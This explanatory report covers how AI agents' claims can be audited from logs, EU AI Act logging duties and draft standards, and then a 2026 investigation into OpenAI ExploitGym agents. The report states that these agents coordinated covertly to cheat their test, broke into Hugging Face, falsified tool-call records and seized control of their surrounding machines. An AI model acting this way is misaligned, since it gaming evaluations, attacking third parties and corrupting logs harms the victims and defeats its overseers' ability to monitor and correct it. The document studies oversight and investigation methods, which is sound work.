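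The argument fails at step 3 if the gateway's log is included, because that log lists two deliveries in one history and three in the other. On its own, the gateway's log shows that the third email was sent, but not whether anyone approved it. If the grant log is complete and contains no grant for that email, the claim is false in every history that fits the records.

One authenticated violation is therefore enough to refute the claim, even if half the other records are missing. To support the claim, the reviewer needs independent records that would have revealed any violation, and must find none in them. Zhao proves that such records are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. A gateway log is of little use if the agent has another way to send email.

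### Testing the assumptions

The proofs assume that the operator may leave actions out of its log but never adds one that didn't happen. Real software can add false entries, as Dai and colleagues showed when they made a harness insert an invented test result. Allowing for false entries doesn't make the agent's log any better as evidence, because it only increases the number of histories that fit the same records. But it makes contradictions less certain. In state C, for example, a software fault could have credited the agent with an email that a person sent from the same account.

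Independent writers are also assumed to be honest and accurate. In the example, all three logs belong to the same firm, so an outsider would have to trust that the identity team, the IT department and the agent's team hadn't coordinated. The separation between the teams might satisfy the firm's own auditor. The recipients' copies of the emails would help an outsider, who would need to know whom to ask for them.

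Even an honest gateway might fail to log one delivery in 10,000. Under Zhao's definition, a sound rule can never be wrong, so a log with a known fault like that could not support a claim at all. Professional auditors usually accept a small risk of error. Suppose the gateway lists 10,000 emails, and an auditor checks a random 299 and finds no violations. The auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% broke the policy. That is decent evidence that nearly every email was approved, but poor evidence that all of them were, because nearly 100 could still be unapproved.

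For a rule like P-7, a program could match all 10,000 deliveries to grants, so nobody would need to sample. Sampling is more useful for rules that require judgement, such as "the agent never discloses anything that could identify a client".

The last assumption is that an approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's holder. This is false if someone else gave the approval on the holder's unlocked laptop.

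Zhao hasn't tested the method on real logs. The paper proposes planting known violations, removing fields or whole records, and measuring how often reviewers reach the right verdict and how long they take. Until someone runs this test, nobody will know how much work it takes to check claims this way.

### Other common claims

Zhao applies the method to five other statements that operators make:

| Claim | What would settle it | What stays out of reach |
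|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Version numbers in the run's record for the model, tools and controls, matched to those in force | Whether documentation of the model alone covers the system's controls |
| "Every external action is logged" | A comparison in both directions with a record that every such action must reach | An action that bypassed every recorded path |
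| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy's text and version, checked against the records of actions and approvals | Rules that depend on meaning |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Signatures and hashes checked against an outside party's copy, plus a record the agent doesn't write | Events that no second record covers, and proof that nobody could tamper with the log |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions" | The exact version tested, with each data source compared with a trivial method | Performance in a new setting |

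Zhao illustrates the last row with CatchBench, a benchmark the author helped write. One test is to identify which of 1,187 agent configurations grant more access than their task needs. A set of rules based on security guidance had an overall F1 of 0.654, while flagging every configuration scored 0.601. On two of the six sources of configurations, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. On a third, a method that used only the order of the declarations scored a perfect 1.000, so a high score on that source is weak evidence of skill. A buyer who saw only the overall F1 would not know how close it was to the score for flagging everything, or how results differed between sources.

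### How current agents measure up

Zhao's method builds on *Auditable Agents*, whose conditions for a defensible verdict appeared at the start. Nian and colleagues call them dimensions and propose ways to measure each one. The email case shows how each can fall short:

| Dimension | Main measures | Weakness in the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions recorded, and of required fields that survive | The agent's log lacks the fourth email |
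| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases recorded, such as retries and approvals | The log holds a chat confirmation but no grant |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can decide | An hour of grants is missing |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a full chain from user to tool | A shared account hides the sender |
| Evidence integrity | A scale running from no protection to signed entries | The log is signed but may be incomplete |

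Nian and colleagues don't say what score is good enough. Their integrity scale is also easy to misread. The log in state E reaches the top level because its entries are signed, even though it may be missing an email. Zhao's later paper addresses this by treating completeness as a separate condition.

Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. They found 617 security weaknesses and classed 269 as critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They treat these weaknesses as indirect evidence of poor auditability, arguing that an insecure tool can't produce a trustworthy record. The connection is loose, because a project could have insecure tools and still log every call properly.

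Their evidence that better records are practical is stronger. A program called Aegis checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. This typically added 8.3 milliseconds per call, a negligible delay when a model takes seconds to reply. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent made each call, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

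The paper also tests what a reviewer can recover when the logs are gone. The method adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's text as it is written, so someone with the key can later identify which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in teams of four to six agents. In a harder test with all agent names removed, attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so if these scores are simple shares of correct answers, they are within the range expected from chance. The method also can't show whether an agent complied with a policy.

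Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves, and they acknowledge that they haven't carried out a complete audit of any deployed system.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk AI systems. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it is used for or which product it is part of. An agent that screens job applicants probably would, while Dana's bookkeeping assistant almost certainly wouldn't.

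The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires a high-risk system to "technically allow" the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after its sale, or to monitoring by the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain at a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. That is fairly close to what a reviewer needs. For an agent that sends email, the provider has to work out whether the log should include the recipient or the approval.

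Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has a matching duty under Article 19, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

These duties cover logs "automatically generated by" the AI system. The firm's grant log and its gateway's delivery log come from other software, so they probably fall outside the duties. But the verdict in state C depends on the grant log, and only the delivery log records the fourth email in state E. A firm could keep its agent's log for the full six months, delete the other two after a week and still comply with these articles. The reviewer would then have only the agent's log, which can't support the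 claim.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence of either.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

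Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment agent that went on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The amendment also gives operators supervised by the EU's AI Office a reason to be truthful, because they can be fined for answering its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. That makes Zhao's assumption about invented entries somewhat more realistic for them, although the Office would still need a way to discover that an answer was incomplete.

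### The standards are still drafts

The details that the Act leaves open are meant to come from technical standards. The European Parliament and Council cite delays in preparing them as one reason why compliance had become harder than expected. The main drafts stood as follows in September 2026:

| Draft | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Capabilities and an information model for logging events in AI systems |
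| prEN 18229-1 | Under approval | Logging under Article 12 of the EU AI Act |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Initial public draft, July 2026 | Templates for documenting datasets and models |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Initial public draft, August 2026 | Evaluating AI systems |

The documentation draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined field for an approval step or for the rules that decide whether an agent's action takes effect. NIST's evaluation draft warns that benchmarks often measure proxies, which supports Zhao's advice on the evaluation claim.

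ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* is meant for use alongside a risk management system, so an organisation's own view of its risks will probably influence what it logs. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European standards body CEN, refers to the ISO/IEC draft. The CEN draft matters more for the Act because, if the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. CEN lists a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties begin.

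Three definitions in CEN's draft bear on the email claim. One of them defines an event to include an expected change that doesn't happen, so a missing approval could count as an event to log. That would improve on logs that record only what the agent did.

CEN defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is much more demanding than the usual meaning, that nobody has altered the entries. A vendor could truthfully say that a signed log has integrity in the usual sense even if the log doesn't meet CEN's definition. Buyers should ask which meaning a vendor is using.

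Under Article 12, traceability means being able to reconstruct from the system's logs whether it was working as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. This is closer to the claim that the deployed agent matches its documentation than to a claim about approvals. Because the system generates the logs itself, they can't rule out an omitted action.

The minimum log in AIMS, the draft system for agent identity, leaves out arguments such as an email's recipient, so an operator could log everything AIMS requires and still be unable to show that the email complied with P-7. Zhao suggests adding the arguments to the minimum fields and asking each deployment to name a second writer for every kind of consequential action.

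### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

A log that can settle the email claim contains personal data, including who approved each email and who received it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, organisations may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. People can also ask organisations to erase their data, with exceptions for data needed for legal duties or legal claims.

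The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. But if a potential harm is irreversible, CEN's draft requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take years. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between full audit records and data minimisation but don't resolve it.

Deleting logs can change the verdict on a claim. The unapproved email in state C went out on 6 March. If the firm deletes its logs after six months and the recipient complains in October, the records that would have contradicted a claim in August no longer exist, so the claim is undecidable.

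Hash chains make deletion harder. But if a recorder stores each event's contents separately, as Agent Flight Recorder does, the operator can delete the contents, along with any random data mixed into their hash, without breaking the chain. The remaining record shows which tool ran and when, but not what it did. Whether the leftover hash counts as personal data may depend on whether anyone can link it to a person.

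Destroying only the key to the payroll event would achieve nothing while the operator still held the recorder's master secret, because the program could recalculate the key from it. The operator would have to delete the encrypted contents and any backups of them.

It is better not to collect unnecessary data in the first place. Zhao recommends that a second record hold only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on who can read it and how long it is kept. For P-7, those fields would be the time, the recipient, the attachment's hash, the grant, the approver and the program that sent the email. If Dana's charity adopted the policy, its gateway could keep those fields without storing anyone's salary.

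But a minimal record is useful only for the questions someone planned for. If Tom later complained that an email's text had revealed a colleague's pay, neither the hash of the attachment nor the name of the approver would show whether it had. The charity could keep the full contents for a few weeks and the minimal fields for a year or two, and suspend deletion whenever someone complains.

It could also have its accountant check each month's claim soon after the month ends, while all the records still exist, then delete the details and keep the verdict. Anyone who later questioned the verdict would have to rely on the accountant, since the evidence would be gone.

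## What did the 2026 Hugging Face investigation show about reviewing agents in practice?

The email example used records that Zhao made up for it. In August 2026, three outside researchers had to work from real records after agents at OpenAI broke into another company.

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit known flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was meant to work alone, and many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents left messages for one another on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and many worked together on ways to cheat the test. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company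 that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Records at Hugging Face and OpenAI both tied the attack to OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with a third company. By OpenAI's account, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found OpenAI's server name and the same third-party account in its own investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. That count came from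 outside OpenAI, but it can't be compared directly with METR's headline figures, which are for agents and messages.

### Getting the transcripts

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was five million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 325,000 hours to read them all, or more than 150 working years.

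The researchers therefore had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. METR took no payment for the work but used roughly $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. On the second visit, the researchers tested how complete this set was. They drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

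For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address, 1,196 in all. The researchers drew another 100 messages. This time they found the exact action that wrote 93 of them, and for six more they found the agent but not the action. One remained untraced. (METR's table of these cases adds up to 101, probably because it counts one of them twice.)

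METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is slightly more confident than the sample alone supports, because with one failure in 100, the true share could still be as low as about 95%. Some transcripts also ended early or lost stretches when an agent's environment was reset, and METR estimates that its transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

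This test starts from messages on the board, so it can't identify an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting there. The researchers found that agents also communicated through other channels, which they believe carried a small minority of the traffic. The set provides little information about the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board. The 700 attackers were more than half of the board's users but a small fraction of all the agents launched.

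### Sorting messages and rebuilding the times

The board held about 1.2 million entries, but just over a million were fragments of 5,855 files. Programs sorted the rest by wording into questions, results, coordination, shared information and automated logs. About 82,000 entries fitted none of these categories, and METR thinks most were fragments that the programs failed to recognise. AI agents wrote most of the sorting rules, and the researchers aren't fully confident that the rules work as intended.

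The researchers couldn't tell from wording alone which project a message belonged to, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol go through the transcripts in sections. It selected the five most important messages each agent wrote and the ten most important it read, and summarized their context. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then assigned each message to a project. Terra couldn't reliably distinguish plans to alter transcripts from plans to trick the test's scorer, so the researchers merged the two categories. They did this work at the last minute and didn't check exactly what context Terra had received.

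This method produced about 110,000 messages, many more than the board contained. METR expects that most of the extra messages are ones agents tried to post but couldn't, along with some duplicates.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers looked for places where an agent had seen a clock, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spread the steps between two such readings evenly:

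estimated time = first reading + (steps since first reading ÷ steps between readings) × time between readings

If an agent saw 14:00 and then, twenty steps later, 14:10, the fifth step would get a time of 14:02:30. But if the third step was a command that ran for eight minutes, the fifth happened after 14:08.

To test the method, the researchers hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. Because known times tend to cluster, the test mostly covered stretches where times are easy to estimate. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions. The ten times read from a clock were accurate to within seconds, and the ten estimated times to within a few minutes.

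### What the AI analysts got wrong

GPT-5.6 Sol also read the full set twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. It rated each relevant entry from 1 to 5 for importance. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a report.

The researchers themselves read many messages and some passages from the transcripts. AI analysts had chosen most of these passages, while others came from random samples or from OpenAI staff. A person was therefore unlikely to read a passage that the analysts had overlooked.

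METR calls its AI analysts "often unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while making a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers had no time to read much of the analysis from several of the twelve searches.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as a harmless diagnostic. The analyst's account didn't make the deception clear. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents on the board had approved it.

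Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Using another developer's model for the analysis would have reduced that worry, though that model might have made many of the same mistakes.

Some of the main findings depend on these analysts much more than others:

| Finding | Main evidence | How firm it is |
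|---|---|---|
| Agents coordinated on a message board and attacked Hugging Face | The messages, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own investigation | Firm |
| The transcripts cover most of the board's activity | 100 messages traced to their writers | Fairly firm for this board, weaker for other channels |
| The main events happened in the order given | Reconstructed times | Usually good to within minutes, occasionally hours off |
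| About 700 agents joined the attack | A model's labels | Approximate |
| At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering their transcripts | A model's labels | Depends on the definition, since looser criteria gave about 50% |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Model searches and some reading by hand | Weak, because the searches could have missed cases |

The researchers think a person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But nobody had that much time, and without AI help the researchers could have read only a tiny sample.

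### Two statements about the logs

Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool-call records, and the investigators described all of the falsifications as small. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because the search that found these 96 transcripts missed several cases the researchers already knew about. METR also can't rule out larger falsifications that were harder to detect.

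OpenAI and METR seem to disagree about whether agents changed the logs. OpenAI's report says that "none of the attempts that we observed" to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but METR says that agents altered "outputs in our actual transcripts".

These statements contradict each other only if METR's transcripts are the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors see, and neither report says so outright. OpenAI's sentence comes from a passage about cheating in training and evaluations generally, and covers only the attempts OpenAI observed. As METR understands it, the grader in this test didn't read transcripts, so a false entry couldn't have affected the grade. OpenAI may also have meant that no agent changed a log after it was written, and METR found no successful case of that either.

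There is also reason to think the two reports were describing the same files. METR guesses that a grader that did check the agents' methods would have used transcripts like the ones METR received. OpenAI's staff told the researchers that they were running monitoring systems on transcripts from the incident. If those transcripts were the same files, OpenAI's sentence is hard to reconcile with METR's finding.

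The researchers learned of the falsified records on their third visit and sent OpenAI a revised draft on 19 August, a week before both reports came out. OpenAI therefore probably knew of the finding when it published its own sentence. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report, so METR's wording wasn't a reply to it. OpenAI could resolve this by saying which logs it meant.

### Would signed records have settled more?

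Some critics of the evidence argue that the investigators should never have had to estimate so much. They say the investigators could have verified what happened if a program outside the agents' reach had signed and timestamped every tool call as it ran.

Exact times would have largely settled the order of events. They would have replaced the reconstruction, including estimates that may be hours off. In one case, METR found that several agents had apparently made a discovery before the agent that got credit for it, but METR couldn't rule out an error in its own times.

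Complete records might also have resolved a difference between the two reports. METR says an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, while OpenAI says the agent found 14 at 09:41. The output of the agent's tool calls should show how many it found and how many it tested.

Signed records could also have revealed altered entries, but only if the signing program had monitored what actually ran. The investigators would have needed a second program writing records on a machine that the agents couldn't take over. That would have been hard to arrange, since OpenAI reports that agents gained full control of the virtual machines around some of their sandboxes and, later, of Artifactory.

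The message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed anything important, because they had little reason to and their known attempts failed. If OpenAI had given an outsider a hash of the board every day, the researchers could have checked whether the messages from 8 July had changed by the 20th. A forward-secure log would have similarly protected entries written before the agents gained that access.

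Better records might have saved the most work in identifying missing runs. If OpenAI had kept a numbered list of every run it launched and anchored it outside the company, the researchers could have seen on the first day how many runs their 80 or so initial transcripts left out. If the list also had a closing entry for each run with its number of actions, they could have identified every transcript that ended early. Instead, they learned how much was missing by tracing messages, and OpenAI supplied the fuller set two weeks after their first visit. With a hash of the transcript in each closing entry, they could also have checked OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

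### What better logs would have left open

The two reports describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI says the agents tried to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR says they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because they believed it would check their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Both organizations had the agents' written reasoning, so they were interpreting much the same evidence, and signing that evidence wouldn't have shown which interpretation was right.

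Reviewers also have to interpret events, even when the recorded times are accurate. OpenAI's timeline puts the first write to the new message board at 16:01 on 8 July, while METR dates the board to about 23:00. METR reports that the agent that founded the board posted its first message to others about seven hours after discovering that it could create entries. OpenAI's time is probably for a test entry and METR's for the first message. Many of the messages were too compressed for the researchers to understand without the surrounding transcript, and some remained unclear even with it.

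OpenAI also restricted what the investigators could examine, which better logs would not have changed. The agreement limited them to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the causes of the behaviour in training and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says that the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. The private report included more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI let the investigators publish 30 of them.

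They also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder, METR had argued before the investigation that outsiders should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data for similar cases. Investigators could learn more about why the agents acted as they did from those experiments than from any log of the incident.

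METR depends on companies inviting it to investigate, and it acknowledges that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from allowing investigations, but says it stands by its conclusions. Readers have to take that partly on trust, even if the transcripts are cryptographically signed.

Someone also has to act on what the records show. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's security staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't recognise the messages' significance at the time.

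OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after learning from the incident what to look for, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would detect a different kind of attack.
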